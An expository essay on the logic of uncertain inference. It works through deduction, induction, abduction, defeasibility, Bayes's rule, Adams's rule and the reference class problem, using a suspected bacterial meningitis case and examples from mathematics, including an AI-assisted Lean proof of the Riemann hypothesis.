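# Reasoning without soundness: deduction, induction, abduction and the logic of defeasible inference

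## Deduction, induction and abduction

In logic, an argument is sound when its premises are true and its conclusion cannot be false if they are. Mathematical proofs aim at this standard, which few other arguments meet. Weather forecasts, medical diagnoses, court verdicts and most beliefs about other people's motives come from inferences that can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, yet people act on them. Philosophers usually divide such inference into induction, which starts from observed cases or frequencies, and abduction, which starts from the question of what would explain the evidence. Both raise the problem of what, if anything, entitles a reasoner to trust them and, more practically, when a conclusion that may be false is good enough to act on. Since the early 1980s, computer scientists and philosophers have built formal systems, known as defeasible or non-monotonic logics,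 that give rules for drawing conclusions a reasoner may later have to withdraw.

### The patient

A patient arrives at a hospital with fever, a stiff neck and confusion. Bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, can cause these symptoms. It is often fatal. In *Outcomes of adults with community-acquired bacterial meningitis in the Netherlands*, Drost, Schepers and colleagues (2025) followed 2,974 patients, of whom 17% died. A doctor can test for the disease by drawing fluid from the spine and trying to grow bacteria from it, but the patient can't safely wait for the result. In its meningitis guidelines, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2025) advises hospitals to give antibiotics as soon as they suspect the disease, ideally within an hour, without waiting for tests. So the doctor must decide, before the result is back, whether to treat.

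Part of the doctor's reasoning may carry a guarantee. Suppose the patient's record shows that penicillin once nearly killed them. Penicillin belongs to a family of antibiotics, the beta-lactams, which also includes ceftriaxone, one of the two drugs that WHO recommends first. WHO also advises against any beta-lactam after a life-threatening reaction to one. The doctor can reason:

1. Nobody who has had a life-threatening reaction to a beta-lactam should receive a beta-lactam.
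2. This patient has had such a reaction.
3. Ceftriaxone is a beta-lactam.
4. So this patient should not receive ceftriaxone.

This is deduction, inference that aims at validity. The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion cannot be false if all its premises are true.

Now change one detail, so that the record shows only a mild rash after penicillin. Ceftriaxone belongs to a branch of the family, the cephalosporins, which according to WHO are safe in most cases of non-severe penicillin allergy:

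1. Most people with a mild penicillin allergy can safely take a cephalosporin.
2. This patient has a mild penicillin allergy.
3. So this patient can safely take ceftriaxone.

The two arguments look alike, but the second rests on "most", and the patient may belong to the minority. This is induction, inference from observed cases or frequencies to unobserved cases, a wider population or a general claim. Ter Horst, van Zeggeren and colleagues (*Predictors of unfavourable outcome in adults with suspected central nervous system infections*, 2023) found that 138 (12%) of 1,152 episodes in which Dutch doctors suspected a central nervous system infection were bacterial meningitis. A doctor who expects about 12% of next year's suspected cases to be bacterial meningitis is reasoning inductively.

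Neither argument addresses the main question of what the patient has. To answer it, the doctor looks for a condition that would explain the symptoms. Influenza would explain the fever and perhaps the confusion, but not the stiff neck. Bacterial meningitis would explain all three. WHO's *Preparedness and response to bacterial meningitis outbreaks* (2026), a toolkit for frontline health workers, advises strong suspicion when the three symptoms come on together within 48 hours, but warns that cerebral malaria and viral meningitis can look much the same. If the doctor weighs these possibilities and settles on bacterial meningitis as the best explanation, that is abduction, which means inferring something because it would explain the evidence.

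The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) distinguishes two senses of "abduction". In the older sense, abduction is generating hypotheses, as when the doctor first thinks of meningitis. In the sense now usual, it is accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence best, which philosophers also call inference to the best explanation.

### Valid, sound and reliable

Validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion. An argument is sound when it is valid and all its premises are true. If the doctor is holding someone else's record, the second premise of the first ceftriaxone argument is false. The argument is still valid, but it is no longer sound.

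Logicians also call a rule of inference sound when it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Modus ponens, which infers *Y* from *if X then Y* and *X*, is sound. It is a fallacy, called affirming the consequent, to infer *X* from *if X then Y* and *Y*. The OpenStax textbook chapter *Types of Inferences* gives the example of a town whose schools must close after more than three inches of snow. Closed schools don't prove that this much snow fell, because a power cut may be the reason. The doctor's diagnosis has much the same form. Meningitis would produce these symptoms, the patient has these symptoms, so the patient has meningitis. This is a fallacy as a deduction, so anyone defending it must treat it as another kind of inference.

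Like induction, the diagnosis is ampliative, meaning that its conclusion goes beyond what the premises contain. "I have hated every beet I have eaten, so I dislike all beets" is ampliative because it covers beets the speaker has never tasted. No rule for ampliative inference can be sound, because the premises can be true while the conclusion is false. Such a rule can still be reliable if it usually leads from true premises to a true conclusion in the conditions where people use it.

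In suspected meningitis, for example, a laboratory can count the white cells in the spinal fluid well before a culture has grown, and in bacterial meningitis most of these cells tend to be granulocytes. Staal, Olie and colleagues (2024), in *Granulocytes in cerebrospinal fluid of adults suspected of a central nervous system infection*, examined 541 episodes with raised white-cell counts. In 350 of these, granulocytes made up half of the cells or fewer, and only 8 of the 350 were bacterial meningitis. The rule "half or fewer granulocytes, so no bacterial meningitis" was therefore right 98% of the time, which makes it reliable, but its eight errors make it unsound. The companion rule, "mostly granulocytes, so bacterial meningitis", was right in 109 of 191 episodes, or 57%. It was right only 41% of the time among patients whose white-cell count was no higher than 3,000 per cubic millimetre,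 so how far a doctor can rely on it depends on which patients the doctor sees. These percentages describe past patients. David Hume asked in the eighteenth century whether past cases give any reason to expect the same of the next one.

### What a further premise can undo

Deductive logic is monotonic: adding premises never removes a conclusion. If we add to the first argument that the patient is pregnant, over sixty or a doctor, it still follows that this patient should not receive ceftriaxone. People can withdraw a deduced conclusion by rejecting a premise. If a colleague points out that the record is another patient's, the doctor drops a premise and, with it, the conclusion. If the doctor kept the old premise alongside the new one, the conclusion would still follow.

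The inductive argument lacks this protection. Most people with a mild penicillin allergy can safely take a cephalosporin, and this patient has a mild penicillin allergy. If we then learn that this patient collapsed after a dose of ceftriaxone last year, both premises remain true, but nobody would still conclude that a cephalosporin is safe for this patient.

Much the same happens to the diagnosis of meningitis if the patient has just flown home from a region with malaria and a blood test finds the parasite. Cerebral malaria could then also explain the symptoms, so meningitis is no longer so clearly the best explanation. The test has not ruled it out, however, and WHO tells staff in its toolkit to start malaria treatment while continuing to investigate meningitis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on abduction gives an everyday example. Someone sees two estranged friends out jogging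 together and infers that they have made up, then learns that they are former business partners with money matters still to settle, which could also explain the jogging.

An inference is defeasible when it is reasonable now but the reasoner may have to withdraw it on learning more. The doctor's diagnosis and the inference about the joggers are both defeasible. Information that removes the support for such a conclusion is called a defeater. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished defeaters that favour the opposite conclusion from those that only break the link between premises and conclusion. Some authors use "defeasible" more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* applies it only to inference from generalisations that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". The entry excludes abduction and scientific induction because their formal study is still rudimentary,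 but that is no reason to think their conclusions are harder to overturn.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman (1973) wrote defeasibility into the conclusion itself. On his formula, the reasoner infers both that Y holds because of X and that no evidence undermines this whole conclusion. A doctor would find it hard to justify such a conclusion before the most important test result arrives.

### Frequencies or explanations

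Induction and abduction are both ampliative and defeasible. They are usually distinguished by whether the reasoner appeals to explanation, the criterion adopted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on abduction. Induction relies only on observed frequencies or statistics. If 96% of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is a Flemish college student, the inference that Louise speaks both is inductive. Abduction may also use frequencies, but it relies partly on explanation. Someone who has seen many grey elephants and no others may infer abductively that all elephants are grey, on the grounds that this would best explain the sightings. Another person could reach the same conclusion inductively by projecting the observed frequency. The written argument alone may therefore not show which kind of inference was made.

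In *The inference to the best explanation* (1965), Harman argued that every warranted generalisation from observed instances is a special case of inference to the best explanation. The chapter *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* summarises the idea: we may move from "all observed A's are B's" to "all A's are B's" when the second statement is the best explanation of the first. Two examples from John Norton, which the chapter quotes for another purpose, lend this some support: "some men are mortal, so all men are mortal" and "some men are Greeks, so all men are Greeks". The two inferences have the same form but only the first is any good, so something besides form must make the difference, and explanation is a plausible candidate. Harman's thesis fits less well where the conclusion concerns one person. We can infer that Louise probably speaks two languages from the fact that 96%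 of her fellow students do, but her speaking them does not explain that fact. Other philosophers have instead tried to treat abduction as a kind of induction.

Whichever reduction succeeds, a doctor has reason to distinguish induction from abduction, because they go wrong in different ways. The 12% figure from the Dutch hospitals may mislead if this patient comes from a very different population, while the diagnosis may be wrong because nobody thought of the true cause.

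Many of these terms are newer than the ideas they name. Aristotle observed that everyday reasoning relies on generalisations that hold only "for the most part", and John Woods, in *Abduction and Inference to the Best Explanation*, finds an undeveloped hint of abduction in what Aristotle called *apagōgē*. The modern notion comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. In his best-known schema, a surprising fact gives us reason to suspect that whatever would make it unsurprising is true. In *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis* (1878), Peirce had defined the three kinds of inference in terms of a rule, a case and a result. Suppose the rule is that bacterial meningitis stiffens the neck, the case is that this patient has it, and the result is that this patient's neck is stiff. Deduction goes from the rule and the case to the result, induction from cases and results to the rule,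 and "hypothesis", his early name for abduction, from the rule and the result to the case. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), he admitted that he had at one stage been so absorbed in induction that he forgot what was distinctive about abduction.

### Bayes's rule

Probability theory gives the doctor a way to put a number on the diagnosis. The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of A among the cases where B holds:

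P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is not zero.

Let H be the hypothesis that the patient has bacterial meningitis and E the evidence, here the three symptoms together. From the definition, P(H and E) = P(E | H) × P(H). The symptoms occur either with the disease or without it, so P(E) is the sum of two such products, one for H and one for not-H. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives Bayes's rule:

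P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H)]

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence is in, and P(H | E) is the posterior, its probability afterwards.

For illustration, suppose that 10% of the patients whom this hospital suspects of such an infection have bacterial meningitis, that 80% of those with the disease show all three symptoms, and that 20% of the others do. Then

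P(H | E) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31.

The calculation is easier to follow with numbers of patients than with decimals. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have meningitis, and 80 of these show the symptoms. Of the 900 without it, 180 show them. So 260 patients have the symptoms, and 80 of them, about 31%, have meningitis. It would be a mistake to give 80% as the answer, because that is the probability of the symptoms given the disease, and the doctor needs the probability of the disease given the symptoms.

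The calculation is shorter with odds. The prior odds are 1 to 9. The symptoms are four times as likely with the disease as without it, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 4 to 9, which is again a probability of 31%.

The prior is close to the 12% that ter Horst and colleagues found, but the 80% is generous. Drost and colleagues recorded all three symptoms in only 39% of the 2,795 patients for whom they had the information. Replacing 80% with 39% and leaving the other figures unchanged lowers the posterior to 18%. If the symptoms were also rarer among the other patients, at 10% instead of 20%, the posterior would be about 30%, because the ratio of the two rates would again be close to four.

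Abduction can also select an explanation that is probably false. At a posterior of 31%, bacterial meningitis may well be the most likely single diagnosis, if no other reaches that figure, but the patient more likely has something else.

The posterior can serve as the prior for the next piece of evidence. Suppose the laboratory reports that most of the white cells in the spinal fluid are granulocytes. Staal and colleagues found this in 94% of episodes of bacterial meningitis and 20% of other episodes, a likelihood ratio of 4.7. The odds of 4 to 9 become 18.8 to 9, and the probability rises from 31% to 68%. If granulocytes had been in the minority, the probability would have fallen to about 3%. Both results assume that the finding is as informative among patients with the three symptoms as in the whole study group. If patients with all three symptoms tend to have more granulocytes whatever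 their illness, 68% is too high.

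## What a sound argument guarantees and what it leaves out

If the three premises of the argument against giving ceftriaxone are true, its conclusion must be true too, but the argument's validity is no evidence that the premises are true. The doctor knows about the patient's life-threatening reaction from a hospital record, which is testimony, and whoever wrote the record may have relied on the patient's memory. The advice against giving such a patient another beta-lactam is an induction from what happened to earlier patients. The doctor probably learned from a textbook that ceftriaxone is a beta-lactam. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington (1995) points out in *The Logic of Uncertainty* that perception, memory and testimony can all leave us less than certain. The doctor can therefore be sure that the argument is valid and still have some doubt that it is sound.

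### Adams's rule

The uncertainty of a claim is the probability that it is false, so a claim that is 95% probable has an uncertainty of 5%. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises:

u(C) ≤ u(P₁) + u(P₂) + … + u(Pₙ)

The philosopher Ernest Adams built a logic of probability on this rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Patrick Suppes first established the rule in 1966. It holds because the conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that cannot exceed the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false. The probability equals that sum when no two premises can be false together, and it is smaller when their errors overlap.

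In Edgington's example, a notice announces that either Dullard or Bright will give this week's logic lecture. A student meets Bright hurrying the other way to an appointment, concludes that Dullard will lecture, and goes to the pub. The notice may be wrong and Bright may be lying. But if the student is 99% sure of each premise, he should be at least 98% sure of the conclusion.

An invalid argument sets no such minimum. Suppose Mary is 90% likely to score higher than John on a test, and John is 80% likely to score higher than Sue. Then Mary is at least 70% likely to score higher than Sue. If they are playing tennis instead, the same figures put no limit on the probability that Mary beats Sue, because Mary can beat John and John can beat Sue while Sue beats Mary.

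Small doubts add up, however. If a valid argument needs ten premises and each is 95% probable, their uncertainties sum to 50%, so the argument guarantees only that its conclusion is at least 50% probable. The worst case arises when no two premises are ever false together. Out of 100 cases, each premise is then false in a different five, which leaves 50 in which all ten are true. With twenty such premises, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero. If the ten premises are independent, meaning that the truth of one does not affect the probability of the others, all ten are true with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

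A doctor might reason inductively, in a single step, that 90% of patients like this one can safely take the drug, so this one can. If the doctor is certain of the premises and knows nothing else relevant, the conclusion is 90% probable. Even if the doctor is only 90% sure of the premises, the conclusion is still at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% probable, which is far higher than the minimum that the valid argument with ten premises guarantees. An argument can go wrong in its premises or in the link between them and the conclusion, and validity removes only the second risk.

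One remedy is to draw a weaker conclusion that can still be true if a few premises are false. Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people, 629 of whom say that they are Democrats. It follows from the 1,000 answers that exactly 629 are Democrats, but this conclusion depends on every answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, Adams's rule guarantees no minimum probability above zero for it. "At least 600 are Democrats" also follows, and it can be false only if 30 or more of the 629 answers are wrong. Since an average of 6.29 of them will be wrong, the probability that 30 or more are wrong is at most 6.29/30, or 21%, so this conclusion is at least 79% probable.

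If the errors are also independent, the chance of 30 or more is below one in a billion. Adams and Levine point out that independence is itself an inductive assumption. They call an inference "deceptively deductive" if it is valid but the probability of its conclusion depends on such an assumption. The 60% figure for ten premises also depends on independence, which would be an unwarranted assumption if all ten came from one careless clerk's notes.

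### What follows and what to believe

Suppose the doctor accepts all three premises of the ceftriaxone argument and then learns that the patient took ceftriaxone last winter without trouble. The argument is still valid, but the sensible response may be to doubt the record of the reaction and give up that premise.

Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, argues that implication and inference are different. Modus ponens does not entitle everyone who believes *if X then Y* and *X* to infer *Y*, because *Y* may be absurd. In that case, they should give up one of the premises. Harman describes reasoning as a procedure for revising beliefs, which can remove them as well as add them.

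Harman's other main objection is that storing every consequence of one's beliefs would clutter a finite mind and waste its time. If the patient has a fever, it follows that the patient has a fever or the moon is made of cheese, and any other claim could replace the one about the moon. Harman also does not think that logic can forbid inconsistent beliefs in every case. Someone who discovers a contradiction may not have time to find its source and may do best to live with it for now. Anyone who thinks that at least one of their beliefs is false already has beliefs that cannot all be true, an observation close to the preface paradox.

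Harman considered the view that logic is a body of truths, like physics but more abstract, with no special authority over reasoning. He found no good objection to it, but still felt that logic must have some special connection with reasoning. He tried to establish that connection through explanation, but judged his attempt a failure. In *Change in View* (1986), he allowed that when one's beliefs immediately imply a claim, this "can be a reason" to believe it.

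The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* calls this problem Harman's challenge and the proposed links between logic and belief "bridge principles". Under one such principle, nobody should believe the premises of an argument they know to be valid while disbelieving its conclusion, though they may give up a premise. Under another, Adams's rule, someone who is 99% sure of both premises and only 50% sure of the conclusion has to change something, but may lower their confidence in a premise instead of raising it in the conclusion. The rule also doesn't require anyone to form an opinion about cheese and the moon. It answers Harman's first two objections fairly well, but he also objects to probabilities in general because they can require more memory and computation than any finite creature has. A full assignment of probabilities covers every possible combination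 of answers to a set of yes-or-no questions. Ten questions have 1,024 combinations, and three hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Even a reasoner who deals only in truth and falsity may be unable to work out what follows from the premises. A truth table checks an argument by listing every combination of truth values for its simple statements, and thirty statements have more than a billion combinations. For arguments that depend on "all" and "some", Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide in every case whether the conclusion follows.

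Reasoners also make mistakes. If a reasoner makes one mistake in every thousand steps on average, and the mistakes are independent, a derivation of a hundred steps has about a 90% chance of being free of error. That is no better than the one-step induction, even though each correct step is valid. Arvid Båve adds in *Validity as Truth-Conduciveness* that it would be irrational to accept the conclusion of a long derivation without first going through the steps, even if the whole inference is valid.

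### Justifying deduction

All this takes the basic rules of deduction for granted. Lewis Carroll's story *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows how hard it is to argue for them. The tortoise accepts two premises, A and B, which together imply Z, but refuses to accept Z. Achilles persuades the tortoise to accept a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, then Z is true. The tortoise still refuses Z. Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true, then Z is true, but the tortoise can go on refusing Z however many such premises it accepts.

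Lewis Carroll's story of the tortoise is commonly read as showing that logic must contain rules as well as truths. Harman replies that accepting a rule as a statement would not get the tortoise to draw the conclusion either. The tortoise lacks a readiness to infer, which people need for inferences of every kind.

Susan Haack's *The Justification of Deduction* (1976) presents the difficulty through an attempted proof that modus ponens never leads from truth to falsehood. Suppose *if X then Y* and *X* are both true. By the truth table for "if", whenever both are true, *Y* is true. So *Y* is true. This last step is itself an instance of modus ponens, so the proof uses the rule it is meant to support.

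Haack then showed that a bad rule can support itself in the same way. To justify affirming the consequent, assume that the conditional *if X then Y* and its consequent *Y* are both true. By the truth table, if *X* is true, then if the conditional is true, *Y* is true. The part after the first "then" is true, because we assumed that the conditional and *Y* are both true. So, by affirming the consequent, *X* is true. Anyone who already trusts the fallacy will find this as convincing as the argument for modus ponens.

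Michael Dummett had proposed a partial answer in a lecture, also called *The Justification of Deduction* (1973). A circular proof cannot persuade someone who doubts the rule, but it can explain to someone who accepts the rule why it works, in this case by connecting modus ponens with the meaning of "if". That is a modest achievement, since hardly anyone doubts modus ponens. Båve argues that the demand for justification would never end if every rule needed one before anyone could use it, and that bad rules would qualify if people were entitled to any rule they were disposed to follow. He concludes that people may use basic rules without first justifying them, provided that the rules do tend to lead to the truth.

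Nobody can justify induction without circularity, but the same is true of deduction, so circularity alone is no reason to trust one and reject the other. This parity gives no positive reason to trust induction, however. Nobody can describe a case in which *if X then Y* and *X* are true, with "if" as the truth table defines it, and *Y* is false. By contrast, even someone who trusts induction completely can easily describe a case in which an inductive argument has true premises and a false conclusion, since the next patient may belong to the minority. Affirming the consequent can also have true premises and a false conclusion. The case of schools closing because of a power cut is enough to refute it as a deductive rule, even if it can be used to justify itself.

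The difference may be slightly less sharp than this suggests. "This sentence is false" leads to a contradiction if we combine the usual rules of logic with the principle that a sentence and the claim that it is true imply each other. Logicians usually respond by restricting one of the rules. Thomas Hofweber would keep them all, but as generalisations with exceptions. Båve thinks this asks too little of a good deductive rule, which he says must preserve truth in almost every instance. If he is right, deduction and induction are both judged by their reliability, and deduction is far more reliable. The exceptions involve peculiar sentences like "This sentence is false", so his proposal would make no difference to the doctor.

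### The unstated premise

Deductivists hold that a good inductive argument is really a valid argument with an unstated premise. Silva (2023), in *Coherence of Inferences*, goes further and argues that any coherent inference must be deductive, because anyone who draws a conclusion treats the premises as sufficient for it.

The textbook chapter *Introduction to non-deductive arguments* (2024), by Gibbons and Kingsbury, gives an example of an argument that remains non-deductive even after its unstated premise is added. Sherlock Holmes notices that Dr Watson smells of iodoform, has a black stain on his finger and has a bulge in his hat where a stethoscope might be. He concludes that Watson has gone back to practising medicine. Gibbons and Kingsbury take the unstated premise to be that this is the best explanation, but the best explanation can be false. To make the argument valid, Holmes would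 need to add that the best explanation is always true, which nobody should believe.

To see where the uncertainty lies in the doctor's argument about a mild penicillin allergy, suppose its premises are (1) that 90% of people with such an allergy can safely take a cephalosporin and (2) that this patient has such an allergy.

A deductivist could add the premise that whatever is true of 90% of a group is true of each of its members. This makes the argument valid, but it can never be sound because the new premise is false. A narrower premise, "if 1 and 2 are true, this patient can safely take a cephalosporin," may well be true. But if the doctor is certain of 1 and 2, this premise is true exactly when the patient can safely take the drug, so it is 90% probable, the same as the conclusion. Adding it moves the 10% of doubt from the inference to the premises without reducing it.

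The deductivist might instead conclude that this patient can *probably* take the drug, but this argument is not valid either. News that the patient collapsed after an earlier dose would defeat the conclusion, although premises 1 and 2 would still be true. The argument becomes valid if it concludes only that the probability *relative to premises 1 and 2* is 90%. That conclusion remains true after the news because it depends only on those premises, so it no longer helps in deciding what to give the patient.

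Silva replies to the point about withdrawal that valid inference is compatible with changing one's mind. On learning of the collapse, the doctor gives up the added premise and with it the conclusion, much as Harman would allow. This accounts for the withdrawal, and adding the premise exposes an assumption that a colleague can challenge. But it also hides differences in strength. In the textbook's examples, one argument about a politician's honesty starts from a rate of 96% and another from 75%. With suitable premises added, both are valid, and to see that the first is stronger we have to ask how probable the added premises are. Answering that requires the same frequencies that made the first argument inductively stronger.

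Another of Silva's arguments concerns the usual definition of deduction as inference that aims at validity. Under this definition, a person convinced that past cases guarantee the next one is making a deduction. That seems right, but it does not help deductivism, because it is a bad deduction.

### Evidence in mathematics

Mathematicians should have the least trouble with uncertain premises, since they mostly agree on a short list of axioms and prove everything else. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, observe that a proof secures agreement in a way that scientific evidence cannot. But mathematicians still rely on weaker evidence whenever they decide which unproved statements are worth trying to prove.

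In *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), the mathematician George Pólya gave the example of Leonhard Euler, who in the 1730s reached the value π²/6 for the infinite sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … by a method he could not yet justify. The result matched the value he had already calculated to several decimal places. Pólya described the underlying pattern, which is affirming the consequent used as a rule for raising confidence: if A implies B, and B turns out to be true, A becomes more credible.

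James Franklin, in *Non-deductive logic in mathematics* (1987), argued that such evidence gives real logical support short of proof. One of his examples was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of the zeta function, the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … extended to complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part). In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros have real part ½, apart from a well-understood family at the negative even numbers. The positions of the zeros determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average distribution.

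Before anyone had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, computers had checked more than 12 trillion zeros of the zeta function and found every one on the critical line, according to *Levent Alpöge's AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026). Mathematicians had also proved that at least 41.6% of all the nontrivial zeros lie there, and Anthropic reported in 2026 that a research version of its Claude model had raised this to 67.2%. These results did not rule out a zero off the line beyond the range that had been checked.

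By Adams's rule, if the axioms are certain and the hypothesis follows from them, the hypothesis has zero uncertainty. An ideal reasoner would therefore have been certain of it in 1859, and checking zeros could not have made that reasoner more confident. Real mathematicians do not know in advance what follows from the axioms, so they can reasonably doubt the hypothesis, but the usual theory of probability does not allow for such doubt. Work on heuristic arguments and logical induction tries to fill this gap.

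The Mertens conjecture shows how far numerical evidence can mislead. It concerns a running total over the whole numbers that starts at 1 for the number 1. Each later number adds 1 if it is a product of an even number of different primes, subtracts 1 if it is a prime or a product of an odd number of different primes, and changes nothing if it is divisible by the square of a prime. In 1897 Franz Mertens conjectured, from a table of the first 10,000 numbers, that beyond 1 the absolute value of the total after *n* numbers is always less than √*n*. By 1979 computers had confirmed this for nearly eight billion numbers. In 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved it false by showing that the total must at some point exceed √*n* by more than 6%, though they did not find a number at which the conjecture fails.

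The eight billion confirmed cases were weak evidence because they were all small numbers. The ratio of the total to √*n* grows so slowly that exceptions can lie far beyond the reach of any computer. The 12 trillion zeros were a lopsided sample in the same way, since they were the lowest ones. But mathematicians also had other evidence that distinguished the two conjectures. In 1942 Albert Ingham had shown that the Mertens conjecture would require certain exact relations among the zeros of the zeta function, which nobody had any reason to expect. Many experts therefore doubted it long before it was disproved. There was no comparable evidence against the Riemann hypothesis, and André Weil had proved a close analogue of it in the 1940s.

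On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a computer language in which a program can check every step. Andrew Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which are unusually few premises for an argument of this length.

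People's knowledge that the proof is correct still rests partly on observation and testimony. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains why Lean's users and developers were fully confident in it. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that the code proves that statement. Several checking programs in different programming languages had accepted the proof. As in the telephone survey, the overlap matters because an error would have had to get past every checker. For two of the checkers, a formal argument that assumes set theory also shows that no faulty proof can get past them.

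De Toffoli and Duede object that mathematicians want proofs that people can follow and share, and that a formal proof need not provide understanding. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) begins to supply an explanation. The 265-page draft of 22 November derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen further statements in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. Lean has already checked the whole argument, but mathematicians are still working out why it succeeds.

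## How inductive inference works

The 12 trillion zeros that computers found on the critical line supported the Riemann hypothesis by enumerative induction:

All observed A's are B.
So all A's are B.

A more cautious version concludes only that the next A will be B. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* adds the condition that the evidence be plentiful and varied enough, but how much is enough depends on the subject. The Mertens conjecture turned out to be false despite nearly eight billion confirmed cases, while chemists publish the melting point of an element after measuring a few samples. John Stuart Mill asked why one instance is sometimes enough when in other cases a great many prove very little. He wrote that anyone who could answer this "has solved the problem of induction", in a passage quoted in Norton's *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*.

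### One patient, several percentages

The doctor's argument about the mild penicillin allergy applies a known frequency to a single case, a form that philosophers call the statistical syllogism:

90% of A's are B.
This is an A.
So, with 90% probability, this is B.

The reference class problem arises because each case belongs to many groups with different frequencies. Suppose the patient with suspected meningitis has 2,000 white cells per cubic millimetre of spinal fluid, most of them granulocytes. In the Dutch studies, bacterial meningitis accounted for 12% of all suspected infections of the central nervous system, 22% of episodes with a raised white-cell count, 57% of those in which granulocytes also predominated, and 41% of those that met both conditions and had a count no higher than 3,000. The patient belongs to all four groups, so the syllogism gives four different answers.

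The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, here the one with 41%. But the doctor also knows the patient's age, other illnesses and recent travel, and each detail shrinks the class until the patient is its only member. Classes may also overlap. A hospital might have figures for patients over sixty and for patients with weakened immunity, but too few cases of patients in both classes. Reichenbach's advice does not settle which figure to use for a patient who belongs to both.

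Treating the percentage as the doctor's degree of confidence does not remove the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the main interpretations of probability either face a version of the problem or avoid it only by leaving unclear why probabilities should guide anyone's decisions. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, objected to a proposal to treat medical probabilities as confidence about individual patients, because the doctor must still decide which objective considerations should bear on the judgement. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can make the problem much smaller for someone who makes predictions for thousands of patients at once, though they cannot solve it for one individual.

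### Estimating from a sample

The frequencies in these arguments come from samples. If 12% of the observed A's are B, we estimate that about 12% of all A's are B. The reasoning has two steps. First, if the true rate in a large population is near 12%, it follows mathematically that about 95% of random samples of 1,152 will have a rate within about two percentage points of it. Second, since most samples of this size are close to the truth, this one probably is too, which is a statistical syllogism about samples. The estimate is therefore roughly 10% to 14%. With a tenth as many episodes, the margin would be about six points on either side.

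The margin of error covers only chance variation in sampling. Dutch hospital patients are not a random sample of the world's patients, and adding more of them would narrow the margin without bringing the estimate closer to the rate in Niger. Norton points out that a rule for inferring general frequencies from observed ones is incomplete without some assurance about how the sample was chosen.

### Laplace's rule of succession

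To calculate that margin, statisticians start from the population and work out what samples to expect. Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace reasoned in the opposite direction, from a sample to the probability of each possible population, and from there to the probability of the next observation.

Imagine an urn with white and black balls in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and draws again. Laplace began by treating every proportion from 0 to 1 as equally probable. We can picture the proportion as a mark placed at random on a line from 0 to 1. Each draw is another random point on the line, which counts as white if it lands to the left of the mark. After *N* draws, the line has *N* + 1 points on it, including the mark, and these leave *N* + 2 gaps. If we know only the order of the points, the next one is equally likely to land in any gap. When *n*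 of the draws were white, *n* + 1 gaps lie to the left of the mark, so the probability that the next ball is white is

(n + 1) / (N + 2).

The rule of succession gives a probability of 91/102, or about 0.89, that the next ball is white after 90 white balls in 100 draws. If all 100 were white, the probability would be 101/102, or about 0.99, so some doubt would remain.

The rule gives generalisations much lower probabilities than it gives predictions about the next case. After 100 white balls in a row, the probability that the next 100 will all be white is 101/201, about 50%. For the next 10,000 it is 1%, and for an unlimited series it is zero, however many white balls have already come up. The rule therefore supports enumerative induction to the next case but never to all cases.

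To change this, we can give "every ball is white" its own prior probability. If that prior is 10%, with the other 90% spread evenly as before, drawing 100 white balls raises it to 92%. But the result depends on the prior we chose. In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), John Norton objects that the calculation gives us no way to decide which generalisations deserve such a prior. While every known sample of radium was still in Paris, "all radium is in Paris" would have gained probability just as quickly.

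### When order does not matter

Laplace's calculation also assumes that the draws are independent and the contents of the urn never change. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that a simpler assumption, which can also be made about patients, has the same effect. Observations are exchangeable for a reasoner if their order does not affect the probability the reasoner gives them, so that white then black is as probable as black then white. De Finetti proved that anyone who treats an infinite series of observations as exchangeable must assign probabilities as if the observations were independent draws from an urn of unknown composition, with some prior over the possible compositions.

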